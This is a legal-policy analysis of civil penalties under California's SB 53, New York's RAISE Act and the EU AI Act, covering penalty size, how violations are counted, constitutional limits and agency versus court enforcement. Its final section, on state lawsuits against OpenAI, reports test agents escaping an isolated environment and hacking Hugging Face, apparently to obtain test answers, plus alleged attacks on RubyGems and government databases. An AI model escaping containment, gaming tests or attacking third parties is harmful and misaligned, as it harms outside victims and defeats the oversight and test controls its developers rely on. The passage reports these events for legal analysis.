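The company would therefore refuse to pay $100 million for a safeguard that eliminated the risk, even though the safeguard would be worth ten times that much to society. The state cannot correct this by threatening a larger fine, because the company could not pay it after the disaster. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. Limited liability makes the problem worse, since shareholders can lose only their investment.

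The state can do better by penalising the missing safeguard before anyone is hurt. At *p* = 0.25, a $400 million penalty would make the $100 million safeguard worth buying, and the company could afford to pay it. SB 53 allows the state to act before harm occurs, but its penalty is far too small and applies only if the company's framework promised the safeguard. SB 1047 allowed much larger penalties, but mostly after harm had occurred, when a company may no longer be able to pay.

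Legislators could also require companies to carry insurance, which would give insurers a reason to check the companies' safeguards. But insurers may refuse to cover the largest losses, and a catastrophe could bankrupt them too.

### The case against very high penalties

In Becker's model, a government can save money by catching fewer offenders and punishing them more heavily. A $5 billion penalty with a 1 per cent chance of detection has the same expected value as a $200 million penalty with a 25 per cent chance, and the lower detection rate requires far fewer investigators. But the larger penalty would ruin the company that was caught, while about 99 others would go unpunished for the same conduct.

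Companies may also respond differently to a more likely penalty than to a larger one. According to *Certainty of Punishment*, some earlier research found that raising the probability of punishment deters more than raising its severity, while experiments found the opposite.

A higher penalty can also reduce *p*. The company will spend more on its defence, and a judge may interpret the law narrowly to avoid a result that seems unfair. If doubling the penalty from $200 million to $400 million reduced *p* from 0.25 to 0.10, the expected penalty would fall from $50 million to $40 million.

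Very high penalties are riskiest where the duty is unclear, as in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. A company that could lose $200 million by misreading one sentence of its framework would have a stronger reason to keep the framework vague. It might also delay a useful model that posed little risk. These risks are smaller when the penalty is for knowingly lying about a test result, because a company can easily avoid it by telling the truth.

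Penalties for different breaches also need to be set in relation to each other. If withholding documents carried a much lower maximum than the breach they would prove, a company might prefer to withhold them. The AI Act avoids this by applying the same maximum to both, rather than the lower 1 per cent of turnover that Christoph gives for refusing information requests. But with a single maximum for everything, a company that had missed the deadline for an incident report would have less reason to report at all if courts or regulators imposed similar amounts for late and missing reports.

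SB 53 already makes the amount depend on severity, so a judge could impose a small penalty for a late document even if the cap were $200 million. This largely answers the business groups' complaint about paperwork errors. With a $1 million cap, however, a judge cannot impose more than $1 million for a single violation, even if it earned the developer $50 million.

Legislators could instead set the maximum at a multiple of what the company gained. Federal criminal law already allows fines of up to twice an offender's gain. In the example, that limit would be $100 million, half of what deterrence requires at *p* = 0.25. The state would also have to prove how much the company had gained first.

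## Setting the penalty in a particular case

Deciding a penalty requires counting the developer's violations, setting an amount for each within the statutory maximum, and checking that the total is not unconstitutionally large. SB 53's penalty clause, as reproduced by Public.Law, makes the amount "dependent upon the severity of the violation", up to $1 million per violation, but does not define severity or list factors for the judge to consider. New York's RAISE Act also mentions only severity.

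New York's Act caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million, so a judge could impose $10,000. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the fines as "starting at $1 million", but the Act sets no such minimum.

### How other laws set the amount

California judges already use a longer list of factors under the Unfair Competition Law (UCL), the state's general statute against unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices. Section 17206 caps the penalty at $2,500 per violation and directs the judge to consider how serious, persistent and wilful the misconduct was, how long it lasted, the number of violations, and the defendant's assets, liabilities and net worth.

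Most of these factors also bear on severity, so a judge could reasonably use them to set a penalty under SB 53. A developer that deliberately hid an incident for a year has committed a more severe violation than one that misread a deadline. Net worth is less relevant, because a late report is no more severe when a richer company files it. A developer could argue that the California Legislature knew the UCL listed net worth and left it out of SB 53 on purpose.

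The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses a formula, set out in its *Policy on Civil Penalties* (1984), mainly to decide what to accept in settlements:

penalty = economic benefit + gravity × (1 + adjustments)

The economic benefit is what the company gained by breaking the law, including costs it avoided and the return it earned on money it should have spent earlier. Gravity is an amount added for the seriousness of the violation. Officials raise or lower this amount for intent, past violations and cooperation, and they can reduce the total if the company cannot pay. The formula takes away the company's gain but doesn't account for undetected violations, so the penalty can still be too small to deter.

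European privacy regulators work from the maximum instead. The European Data Protection Board, or EDPB, which coordinates the national authorities, published a five-step method in its Guidelines 04/2022 for fines under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR):

1. Identify the conduct and decide how many infringements it involves.
2. Choose a starting amount, based on the type of infringement, its seriousness and the company's turnover.
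3. Adjust for aggravating and mitigating circumstances.
4. Check the result against the legal maximum.
5. Check that the fine is effective, proportionate and dissuasive, and change it if it is not.

The final version of the guidelines, from 2023, sets the starting amount at up to 10 per cent of the maximum for an infringement of low seriousness, 10 to 20 per cent for medium and 20 to 100 per cent for high.

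Article 101 of the AI Act lists factors for setting a fine but no step-by-step method for calculating it. The European Commission can fine a provider only for an intentional or negligent breach. It must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, the principle of proportionality, and any commitments the provider has made to it or under a code of practice. The Commission's Regulation 2026/1755 governs the procedure but does not determine the amount. The Commission could apply the European Data Protection Board's steps for calculating GDPR fines to AI fines, but it is not required to.

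Christoph gives a lower cap of 1 per cent for refused information requests, but Article 101 contains no such cap. The figure seems to come from a different part of the Act. According to Sorena's *EU AI Act Enforcement*, the 1 per cent cap applies to misleading information given to national authorities or to notified bodies, the organisations that certify products. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the mistake would understate the maximum fine by €400 million.

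### What counts as one violation

The number of violations can matter far more than the maximum penalty for each one. In the California Court of Appeal's *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), the penalty was about $302 million, even though the maximum was $2,500 per violation.

Johnson & Johnson's subsidiary Ethicon sold pelvic mesh implants and concealed serious risks, including chronic pain, from doctors and patients. The trial judge counted every misleading set of instructions and every misleading marketing communication as a separate violation. There were 275,195 in total: 153,351 under the UCL and 121,844 under the False Advertising Law, which has the same $2,500 cap. The judge set the penalty at $1,250 per violation, half of what the Attorney General had requested, for a total of $343,993,750.

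The appeal court removed 33,565 of these violations, which were for sales visits, meals with doctors and health fairs, because the state had no evidence of what Ethicon's staff had said at them. The judge had inferred what they said from their uniform training, but the appeal court found that insufficient. That left 241,630 violations and a penalty of $302,037,500. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in February 2023, according to SCOTUSblog's *Johnson & Johnson v. California*.

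Ethicon had wanted the court to count each day of misconduct as one violation. The misconduct lasted 17 years, or about 6,200 days. At $1,250 a day under each of the two statutes, the penalty would have been about $15.5 million, roughly a twentieth of what the company had to pay.

Neither statute defines a violation, so California's courts decide case by case how to count them, seeking a number reasonably related to what the company gained or could have gained. In *People v. Superior Court (Olson)* (1979), prosecutors wanted to count every copy of the newspapers that carried an estate agent's misleading advertisement. Counting copies of the Los Angeles Times alone could have brought the penalty above $2.5 billion under each statute, which the court said would violate due process. It allowed one violation per publication, plus one for each person who read the advertisement or responded to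 it. In *People v. Morse* (1993), a court approved one violation for every letter a lawyer mailed to homeowners. The California Court of Appeal found Ethicon's materials more like the letters in *Morse*, because the company had aimed them at particular doctors and patients.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued in a brief that when advertising is a process, courts should count the consumers a company advertised to rather than its communications. A doctor who received ten brochures would count once, so repetition alone would not inflate the penalty. But Ethicon admitted that it could not determine how many of its printed items were distributed, and counting people would have let it benefit from that lack of knowledge.

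European regulators count infringements differently. The EDPB's draft guidelines treat a company's sending of a large number of marketing emails without a legal basis as one infringement, according to Taylor Wessing's *EDPB at a glance* (2022). The penalty can still be large, because the cap on that infringement rises with the company's turnover. The UCL's cap per violation is very small, so the number of violations has to reflect the scale of the misconduct.

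Like the UCL, SB 53 sets a fixed cap on the penalty for each violation, but its cap is 400 times as high. If a court counted as many violations under SB 53 as in Johnson & Johnson, the maximum penalty would be about $242 billion. Judges will therefore be much more reluctant to count large numbers of violations than they are under the UCL. The wording of SB 53 also suggests smaller counts, with one violation for each document, statement or unreported incident.

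What counts as a single violation is least clear when a company breaks its own framework. If the company promised to run a certain test before every release and skipped it for three models, the state could allege one violation or three. Three seems the better reading, because the company had to decide each time whether to keep the promise. An Attorney General will need a stronger argument to allege a violation for every day or every customer.

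### A late report under four laws

Suppose a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue discovers a critical safety incident on 1 March 2027. It must report the incident to New York by 4 March and to California by 16 March, but it reports to both states on 25 April, 52 days late in New York and 40 days late in California. It also announces on its website that it followed its safety framework throughout. The developer knows this is false, because it had promised in the framework to report incidents on time.

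#### California

The late report is one violation of SB 53 and the false statement is another, so the maximum penalty is $2 million. The state could add a third violation because the developer broke its own framework, which would raise the maximum to $3 million. The developer would object that this punishes it twice for the same late report, and SB 53 does not settle whether the state can do so.

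SB 53 probably treats a late report as a single violation, however long the delay. The law applies when a developer "fails to report an incident as required", which suggests one violation per incident, and it has no clause making each day a new violation. The length of the delay would instead affect severity, and so the amount of the penalty below the cap. If each day of delay were a separate violation, the maximum penalty for the late report and the statement together would be $41 million.

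A judge could use the EPA's formula to choose that amount. Suppose the developer saved $150,000 by putting off investigating and reporting the incident, and the judge set $500,000 for gravity, raised by 20 per cent because the delay was deliberate. The penalty for the late report would be $150,000 + $500,000 × 1.2 = $750,000. But if delaying the report allowed the company to keep a profitable model on sale and earn another $10 million, the formula would give more than $10 million, and SB 53 would cap the penalty at $1 million. The formula is therefore useful in California only when the company gained little from the violation.

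#### New York

The RAISE Act allows a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each "subsequent" one, but does not define "subsequent". If the word means any later violation, the maximum for the late report and the false statement is $4 million, or $7 million with the broken framework included. If it means a violation committed after a court has already penalised the company, every violation in this case is a first one, and the maximum is $2 million, or $3 million with the broken framework.

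The ordinary meaning of the word favours the state, and the Supreme Court of California's decision in *P. ex rel. Lockyer v. R.J. Reynolds* (2005) offers some support too. A tobacco company had given free cigarettes to 14,834 people at six public events. The law set a penalty of $200 for one act, $500 for two and $1,000 for each succeeding act. The trial judge moved up this scale within a single lawsuit, although no court had ruled on the earlier acts, and started again from $200 at each event. The total penalty was $14,826,200.

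The developer could reply that repeat offenders are punished more heavily because they have already had a warning. In criminal law, courts often require an earlier conviction before they apply such increases. The approach in the tobacco case was also only one trial judge's reading of a differently worded statute in another state.

Counting each day of delay as a separate violation would be hard to defend in New York, because the Act sets a daily rate only for problems with the disclosure statement. It would also raise the maximum penalty much more in New York than in California. The New York maximum for the 52 days of delay would be $1 million + 51 × $3 million = $154 million, or $157 million with the false statement.

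The $1,000 daily rate in *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* does not apply to late incident reports. If the developer in the example had also lacked its disclosure statement for the same 52 days, DIGIT could add $52,000 after a hearing. The wording suggests that days before the hearing count, but this is not explicit.

The missing statement might also expose the developer to the larger penalties, of up to $3 million. The Attorney General can sue over any document that the Act requires a developer to transmit, and a disclosure statement seems to be one. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reads the Act this way. The developer could owe this amount on top of the daily penalty, which is expressly "in addition to any other penalty".

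#### The Unfair Competition Law

Suppose the developer also emails its false assurance to 40,000 business customers in California. A court would almost certainly treat the emails as one statement under SB 53. If each email were a separate statement, the maximum penalty would be $40 billion, twice the company's annual revenue.

Under the UCL, the state could ask for one violation per email, as in Johnson & Johnson, if it could show that the assurance was likely to deceive those customers. The maximum would be 40,000 × $2,500 = $100 million, or $50 million at the $1,250 rate. Penalties under the False Advertising Law could double these figures. The developer could therefore owe far more under the UCL than under the statute with the $1 million cap.

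If the false assurance appeared only on the website, the number of violations would be harder to prove. Under *Olson*, a court could count one violation for each person who read it, but the state would need evidence of how many Californians did, perhaps from the company's visitor logs.

#### The European Union

At an exchange rate of one dollar to the euro, the developer's maximum fine under Article 101 is €600 million. The AI Act sets no fixed reporting deadline, so the Commission would first have to show that 55 days was too long. This should not be difficult, since the EU's voluntary code of practice gives signatories 2 to 15 days to make a first report, depending on the harm.

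Article 101 does not cover false statements to the public. The website announcement would be a separate ground for a fine only if the company repeated it in answer to a formal request for information. The announcement could still help prove that the delay was intentional.

If the Commission borrowed the EDPB's method and judged the delay to be of medium seriousness, it would start between €60 million and €120 million. Starting from €90 million and adding 20 per cent for the false announcement would give €108 million. The 20 per cent is a judgement, because the guidelines attach no percentages to aggravating circumstances. The Commission could not calculate the penalty by multiplying a daily rate instead. Article 101 mentions a "periodic penalty payment", a sum that grows until a company complies, but it sets no rate and expressly empowers the Commission only to impose fines.

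| Law | How the violations are counted | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Late report and false statement | $2 million |
| SB 53 | The same, plus the broken framework | $3 million |
| SB 53 | Each of 40 days, plus the false statement | $41 million |
| RAISE Act | Late report and false statement; "subsequent" requires an earlier penalty | $2 million |
| RAISE Act | Late report and false statement; "subsequent" means later | $4 million |
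| RAISE Act | Each of 52 days, plus the false statement | $157 million |
| UCL | Each of 40,000 emails | $100 million |
| AI Act | No count needed; 3 per cent of turnover | €600 million |

### The constitutional limit on fines

The Eighth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits excessive fines. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), a traveller had tried to leave the country with $357,144 in cash without reporting it, and the government wanted to keep all of it. The Supreme Court held that this would be grossly disproportionate to the offence, because the money was lawful and the traveller had deprived the government only of information.

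In *Timbs v. Indiana* (2019), the US Supreme Court confirmed that the Eighth Amendment's ban on excessive fines also binds the states. Indiana had seized a $42,000 car from a man convicted of selling a small amount of heroin, an offence with a maximum fine of $10,000. The ruling changed little in California, where the state constitution has its own ban and the courts had already applied the federal one. In 1989 the Supreme Court left open whether the federal ban protects companies, but California's courts have used it to review penalties against them.

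Courts consider four factors: how culpable the defendant was, how the penalty relates to the harm, what penalties similar statutes impose, and whether the defendant can pay. The Supreme Court of California took these from *Bajakajian* in the R.J. Reynolds tobacco case. The company had posted guards to keep minors out of its tents and said it believed the giveaways were legal. The lower courts treated this as irrelevant, but the state Supreme Court disagreed and sent the $14.8 million penalty back. It held that good faith bears on whether a fine is excessive, even though ignorance of the law is no defence.

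Johnson & Johnson lost on the same test. The appeal court found Ethicon's culpability extremely high and the harm severe, and the penalty was less than 0.5 per cent of the parent company's $70.4 billion net worth. The parties cited only one comparable statute, a federal law with a $1 million limit, which favoured the company but did not outweigh the other factors. The court also rejected the argument that Ethicon had no fair notice of so large a penalty, partly because the $2,500 maximum had been law for decades.

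In the example, a $3 million penalty under SB 53 would be 0.015 per cent of the developer's annual revenue, so the developer would have no serious constitutional objection. A $157 million penalty in New York would be much more vulnerable to challenge, because the developer, like the traveller in *Bajakajian*, failed to give the government information, and California would probably allow no more than $3 million on the same facts. The state could answer that the developer lied deliberately, that it can easily afford 0.8 per cent of its revenue, and that officials lost 52 days when they might have acted on a dangerous model. The lost time would be a persuasive argument only if officials could have done something useful with it.

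In *Hale v. Morgan* (1978), California's Supreme Court struck down a $17,300 penalty, set at a mandatory $100 a day, against a landlord who had cut off a tenant's utilities for 173 days. A judge applying SB 53 or the RAISE Act has more room to choose a lower penalty, because both laws set only a maximum. Even if a New York court counted all 52 days, it could impose $50,000 for each, or $2.6 million.

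The $100 million maximum for the emails would be easier to defend than the $157 million, because the developer would have deliberately deceived 40,000 customers and Johnson & Johnson is a close precedent. But in that case, Ethicon's customers made irreversible medical decisions based on false information. If the AI developer's customers lost nothing by relying on the assurance, a court might well find the maximum excessive.

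An Attorney General who knows about a continuing violation should also warn the company promptly. In *Walsh v. Kirby* (1974), the California Supreme Court invalidated a penalty because officials had collected a series of nearly identical violations before accusing anyone. The court held in the tobacco case that such a delay can count against a fine. Ethicon could not make this argument convincingly, because its 2012 agreement with the Attorney General had put it on notice and it continued the conduct for years afterwards.

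## Whether an agency or a court imposes the penalty

Frontier AI laws differ in who decides that a developer must pay. Legislators have used three designs:

| Design | Who investigates | Who imposes the penalty | How the company can fight it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency fines (EU AI Act) | Commission, through the AI Office | Commission | Ask the EU courts to review the decision |
| Court fines (SB 53) | Attorney General, partly on reports from the Office of Emergency Services | Court, after the Attorney General sues | Defend the lawsuit, then appeal |
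| Mixed (RAISE Act; Illinois is similar) | DIGIT for filings, Attorney General for the rest | DIGIT for filing failures, a court for the rest | Contest DIGIT's penalty at a hearing and then in court; defend any lawsuit |

### What New York's office can impose by itself

The new office in New York's Department of Financial Services has a narrow power to penalise developers, although the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* describes it as created "to enforce the law". Under section 1428 of the General Business Law, in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the office can impose a penalty of $1,000 a day only for a missing disclosure statement or uncorrected false information in one. If a developer doesn't pay an assessment, the office can recover only the amount owed, without a penalty.

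Section 1428 also doesn't authorize the office to stop a company from operating a frontier model without the required statement, so the office could only keep charging the daily penalty.

Section 1427, in the New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026), leaves the larger penalties to the Attorney General and a court. DIGIT can make rules requiring further reports, but the New York State Senate's *Rulemaking authority* (2026) contains no penalty for breaking those rules. The Attorney General could probably sue a developer for not filing such a report, because section 1427 covers any document required "under this article". On 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to pursue violations of the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

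RAISE Act 2.0, the proposed successor, would let DIGIT limit the computing resources a developer uses for training and automated AI research when necessary to reduce catastrophic risk, StateScoop reports. The Attorney General would still have to ask a judge for an order halting a dangerous activity.

### Speed and expertise

An agency that can impose fines itself does not have to persuade other lawyers to take the case or wait for a trial date. California's Attorney General has to sue even over an undisputed late report, and may well decide that a penalty capped at $1 million isn't worth the work.

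A company can undo much of this advantage by contesting the fine. The Commission fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion in 2009 for breaking competition law, and the case lasted until 2024, when the Court of Justice upheld a ruling that had annulled the fine. By comparison, California's lawsuit against Johnson & Johnson took about seven years, from the complaint in 2016 to the US Supreme Court's refusal to hear the case. Agency fines therefore save the most time when the company has no real defence, as with most filing failures, and New York's mixed design uses them only for filing failures. But a developer might fight a small DIGIT penalty hard, because New York courts can treat findings that an agency made after a full hearing as settled in a later lawsuit.

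An agency also learns from repetition. The AI Office reads documents from many providers and can tell when one company's testing is unusually thin, whereas a judge may only ever hear one such case. Expert witnesses can partly make up for the judge's inexperience, and cross-examination may expose a mistake that the agency's specialists all share. An agency may also lack expertise, since DIGIT belongs to a department that has mostly regulated banks and insurers. A weakness of New York's design is that DIGIT will build up knowledge of the developers, but other officials will litigate the cases where that knowledge is most needed.

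### Fairness and independence

Officials who have spent two years investigating a company will find it hard to conclude that they were wrong. The EU relies on later court review to correct them. In *Menarini Diagnostics v. Italy* (2011), which concerned a €6 million fine from Italy's competition authority, the European Court of Human Rights held that an authority may impose such a fine if a court can fully review it.

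The Commission can also reopen a case it has closed, which a plaintiff who loses in an American court ordinarily cannot do. The European Commission's Regulation 2026/1755 allows this if the Commission relied on incomplete or misleading information, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly. A provider that misled the Commission has little basis for objecting, but an honest provider could more reasonably object to the second ground, because its model's risks may change for reasons it does not control.

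Critics of the EU's design can question the Commission's independence, because it is a political executive that also negotiates trade with the United States, where most frontier developers are based. It might delay or soften a fine to help those talks. A judge has no such interest but decides only the cases that somebody brings, and the attorneys general of California and New York are elected politicians who may file a weak case for publicity or avoid a strong one against a popular employer. The mixed design does little to prevent this, because DIGIT cannot sue for the larger penalties when the Attorney General declines to.

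### Why some federal penalties require a jury

The Seventh Amendment to the US Constitution preserves the right to a jury in "Suits at common law" worth more than $20. The phrase refers to an old division between courts of law, which used juries and mostly awarded money, and courts of equity, where a judge sat alone and usually issued orders such as injunctions.

In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court applied this right to an agency's penalties. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, had accused the hedge fund manager George Jarkesy and his firm of misleading investors. The SEC heard the case itself, without a jury, and imposed a $300,000 penalty. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2024) explains that the Court asked two questions.

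In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court first considered whether the SEC's claim was legal or equitable. The remedy mattered most. A civil penalty punishes a wrongdoer instead of restoring what a victim lost, and historically only courts of law could impose that kind of punishment. The claim also closely resembled common law fraud, which juries had long decided. The Court therefore concluded that the Seventh Amendment applied.

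The Court then considered an exception for "public rights", under which Congress can let agencies decide matters such as immigration, tax collection and patents without a jury. It refused to extend the exception to a claim so similar to fraud. It distinguished *Atlas Roofing* (1977), where it had let an agency penalise breaches of workplace safety rules that had no common law equivalent.

If Congress created a federal AI regulator, *Jarkesy* would probably prevent it from imposing a binding penalty for a misleading safety statement, because such a statement closely resembles fraud. A missed reporting deadline is more like a breach of a workplace safety rule, which the Court has allowed an agency to penalize under the public rights exception. Congress would still take a risk by relying on that exception, because the Court warned in *Jarkesy* that judges must treat it "with care".

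### The 2026 ruling on AT&T and Verizon

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) fined four mobile carriers in 2024 for failing to protect customers' location data. The carriers had sold the data to intermediaries, who resold it. The FCC fined AT&T about $57 million and Verizon about $47 million. Both companies paid, then argued on appeal that the FCC had denied them a jury trial. One federal appeals court agreed with AT&T, and two others rejected the same argument from Verizon, T-Mobile and Sprint.

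On 4 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for the FCC. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026), the Court reasoned that an agency may make the first decision without a jury, provided that a jury can decide everything afresh before anyone has to pay. The FCC's orders met this test because they were not binding. The agency could not collect the money itself, charge interest or hold an unpaid order against a company in its other proceedings. If a company refused to pay, the Department of Justice had five years to sue, and the FCC's findings would carry no weight at the trial.

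AT&T and Verizon lost because the Court concluded that they had never been obliged to pay. Justice Clarence Thomas agreed about the Seventh Amendment but would have returned their money because they had believed in good faith that they had to pay. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, ridiculed the idea that two sophisticated companies had misread the statute and paid $100 million by mistake.

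Under the ruling, Congress can safely let an agency propose penalties, but companies can refuse them more easily. The Congressional Research Service expects that more companies may now decline to pay and wait for a lawsuit. The Department of Justice may never bring one, because it has its own priorities and limited staff. Many companies will still pay, because a trial is expensive and few want to defy their main regulator.

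### What state constitutions require

The Seventh Amendment right to a jury in civil cases does not bind state courts. The Supreme Court has applied most of the Bill of Rights to the states, including the ban on excessive fines, but in 1916 it declined to apply the civil jury right, and it has not overruled that decision. *Jarkesy* therefore doesn't prevent DIGIT from imposing its penalty of $1,000 a day. The amendment would apply if a developer managed to move a state's lawsuit into federal court.

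State constitutions have their own jury clauses. California's guarantees a jury for legal claims but not for purely equitable ones, as the law firm Foley & Lardner explains. The leading case is the California Supreme Court's *Nationwide Biweekly Administration, Inc. v. Superior Court of Alameda County* (2020). Prosecutors had sued a debt payment company under the Unfair Competition Law and the False Advertising Law, seeking civil penalties and an injunction. The Court of Appeal followed the federal precedent *Tull v. United States* (1987) and held that a jury should decide whether the company was liable and a judge should set the amount of any penalties.

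The California Supreme Court reversed, holding that a judge decides both. According to Perkins Coie, the court reasoned that the two statutes' broad standards, such as "unfair", call for the flexibility and experience of a court of equity. It also saw the penalties as a way to discourage future misconduct. But the court expressly limited its holding to those two statutes, so it did not settle who would decide a case under SB 53.

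A developer has a good argument for a jury under SB 53. The statute provides only for a money penalty, and most of its duties are specific. Jurors need no training in equity to decide whether a company reported an incident within 15 days. The state could reply that the penalty is also meant to deter, and that the judge has to weigh severity when setting it. That reply is stronger for the amount than for liability, so the most likely result seems to be the division in *Tull*, with a jury deciding liability and the judge setting the penalty. If the state sued under both SB 53 and the Unfair Competition Law, the judge could try the equitable claim first, and those findings could bind the jury on any facts the claims share.

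New York gives parties a jury in lawsuits that seek only money, and a suit for a RAISE Act penalty probably qualifies. DIGIT's smaller penalties go to a court only if the company challenges them. The judge would decide whether substantial evidence supports the office's findings, and would not hold a new trial.

A developer might not want a jury even where it could have one, because jurors may be angrier than a judge at a company that hid a dangerous incident. The state can also ask for a jury.

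### How EU courts review a fine

A provider has two months and ten days to challenge a Commission fine before the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts. It can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law.

The judges can freely change the amount of the fine, but they are more cautious about reviewing the Commission's complex technical judgements. They check that the evidence is accurate, reliable and complete enough to support the Commission's conclusion, but don't normally redo the analysis. A provider would therefore have a better chance of showing that the Commission miscounted the escapes in a replay than of persuading the judges to prefer its own theory of why the model escaped.

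Challenging a fine in court does not suspend the duty to pay it, although the Commission usually accepts a bank guarantee while the case is pending. A US federal agency could not impose a fine on these terms for conduct resembling fraud.

### Limitation periods

Article 10 of Regulation 2026/1755 lists steps that restart the European Commission's five-year period for imposing a fine: a request for documents or information, a request for access to evaluate a model, an invitation to a structured dialogue and the opening of proceedings. The list is not exhaustive, so a provider and the Commission could disagree about whether an informal technical discussion counts.

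If the developer's breach ended when it filed its late incident report on 25 April 2027, the Commission would have until April 2032 to fine it. A request for information in March 2032 would extend the deadline to March 2037. Another request in 2036 would add only one month, because of the ten-year limit. That limit excludes time in the EU courts, so if the courts annulled a fine on procedural grounds, the Commission might still be able to impose a new one.

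Article 11 gives the Commission a further five years to collect a fine once the decision is final. Any action to enforce payment restarts this period, as does a decision changing the amount or refusing to change it. The period is paused while the provider has been given time to pay or a court has suspended enforcement. Article 11 does not cap the total period at ten years.

American state enforcers probably have much less time. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act sets a limitation period for penalties, so the general limits apply, which are one year in California for a penalty owed to the state and three years in New York. If a whistleblower revealed in 2029 that a company had hidden an incident in 2027, California's SB 53 claim could be too late. The Attorney General would have to argue that the failure to report was continuing, or that the year began only when the state could have discovered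 the failure. A claim under California's Unfair Competition Law would be safer because the limit is four years.

### Drafting a law for a new regulator

A state legislature has more freedom than Congress to let an agency impose penalties, but it should reserve this power for breaches that are easy to prove. New York could sensibly extend DIGIT's power to late incident reports when the company admits that the incident was reportable and only the date is at issue. It is better to let a court decide whether a statement was misleading or whether a company departed from an ambiguous framework. The legislature should also separate the agency officials who investigate from those who conduct penalty hearings.

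Congress could give a federal regulator the FCC's procedure, but it would have to leave out interest, penalties for not paying and any other use of an unpaid order against the company. Congress could also let the regulator bring its own lawsuits, an option the Congressional Research Service raises, so that a case would not depend on the Department of Justice.

States could solve the same problem by giving the attorney general a fixed period, perhaps 90 days, to sue or decline in writing, after which the agency could sue instead. They should also write a limitation period into the statute and start it when the state discovers the breach, or reasonably could have. Otherwise a company that hides an incident for long enough may escape the penalty.

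## Suing under general law: the California and Florida cases against OpenAI

A state attorney general can sue an AI developer without an AI statute. Every state prohibits deceptive business practices, and courts have long ordered people to end public nuisances, which are unreasonable interferences with rights the public shares. Florida sued OpenAI under both kinds of law on 1 June 2026 over harm to ChatGPT users. California did the same on 16 November over agents that escaped from OpenAI's tests.

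### What the state has to prove

California's UCL prohibits "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices, and the state can win on any of these three grounds:

- A practice is unlawful if it breaks another law. The state can borrow almost any statute for this purpose, including SB 53.
- The courts have not settled on a single test for unfairness. Under a common version, the judge weighs the harm to victims against the company's reasons for the practice.
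- A practice is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive members of the public. The state does not have to show that the company meant to deceive anyone, or that anyone believed the statement or lost money.

A company accused of deception often replies that its statement was puffery, meaning too vague to be true or false. A slogan about caring deeply for safety is probably puffery, but a claim that staff monitor every test is not, because a court can check it against the logs.

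California's Civil Code defines a nuisance as something that harms health, obstructs the use of property or otherwise interferes with the comfortable enjoyment of life or property. A nuisance is public if it affects a considerable number of people at the same time. Courts also require that the interference be substantial and unreasonable, and that the defendant created it or helped create it. If the state wins, the judge can order the defendant to end the nuisance or pay to have it ended, but nuisance law provides no civil penalty.

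### The attack on Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, while OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of experimental models, its agents exploited a software flaw to reach the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. In a letter to OpenAI on 4 August on behalf of the coalition of 15 states, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) complained that the company had never confirmed that the isolation worked.

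The agents then attacked Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. OpenAI said the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to get into the platform's servers (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Associated Press, 2026). Hugging Face's logs record about 17,600 attacker actions between 9 and 13 July, according to EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026). The company estimates that the agents were inside its systems for about two and a half days.

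Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models, data or software, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI said the incident did not affect customer data, presumably meaning its own customers' data. The agents also compromised part of OpenAI's research infrastructure.

OpenAI made the attack public on 21 July. It says it had linked its agents to the attack only the day before, a week after the last action in Hugging Face's logs. But California says OpenAI claims to have learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. If OpenAI did need its victim to tell it, it will struggle to defend its monitoring.

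### From subpoena to lawsuit

Before California acted, the Alabama attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI on 24 August to find out whether the company had broken Alabama's consumer protection laws (Gold, 2026). The attorney general defined the "July 2026 Intrusion" to include any unauthorised access by any OpenAI model that month, so the company could not limit its answers to the Hugging Face hack (Alabama Attorney General, 2026).

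California opened its investigation in September, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, and served a subpoena on 30 September. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued 47 days later. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of thwarting the investigation. It says the company supplied only public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

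OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office and will continue to. Outsiders cannot settle this dispute without seeing the subpoenas and the company's objections. Forty-seven days is a short time for a large document request, since lawyers can spend months negotiating its scope. But if the state's description is accurate, OpenAI had handed over none of the internal messages and logs that would show what its staff knew. The lawsuit gives Bonta the right to demand those records through discovery, under a judge's supervision.

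### What California alleges

The defendants are OpenAI's nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, and the company it oversees, OpenAI Group PBC. The state mainly claims that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also claims that OpenAI misled customers and the public by assuring them that it kept such tests under strict control.

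In addition to the July attack, the state alleges that OpenAI's agents uploaded thousands of packages to RubyGems, a public library of software, in May and June. RubyGems suspended new registrations from 12 to 16 May, and its administrators removed more than 500 packages. The state also alleges that the agents made about 17,000 edits to a website called DseWiki and attacked foreign government databases that held health information.

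| Issue | What OpenAI or Hugging Face has confirmed | What California alleges |
|---|---|---|
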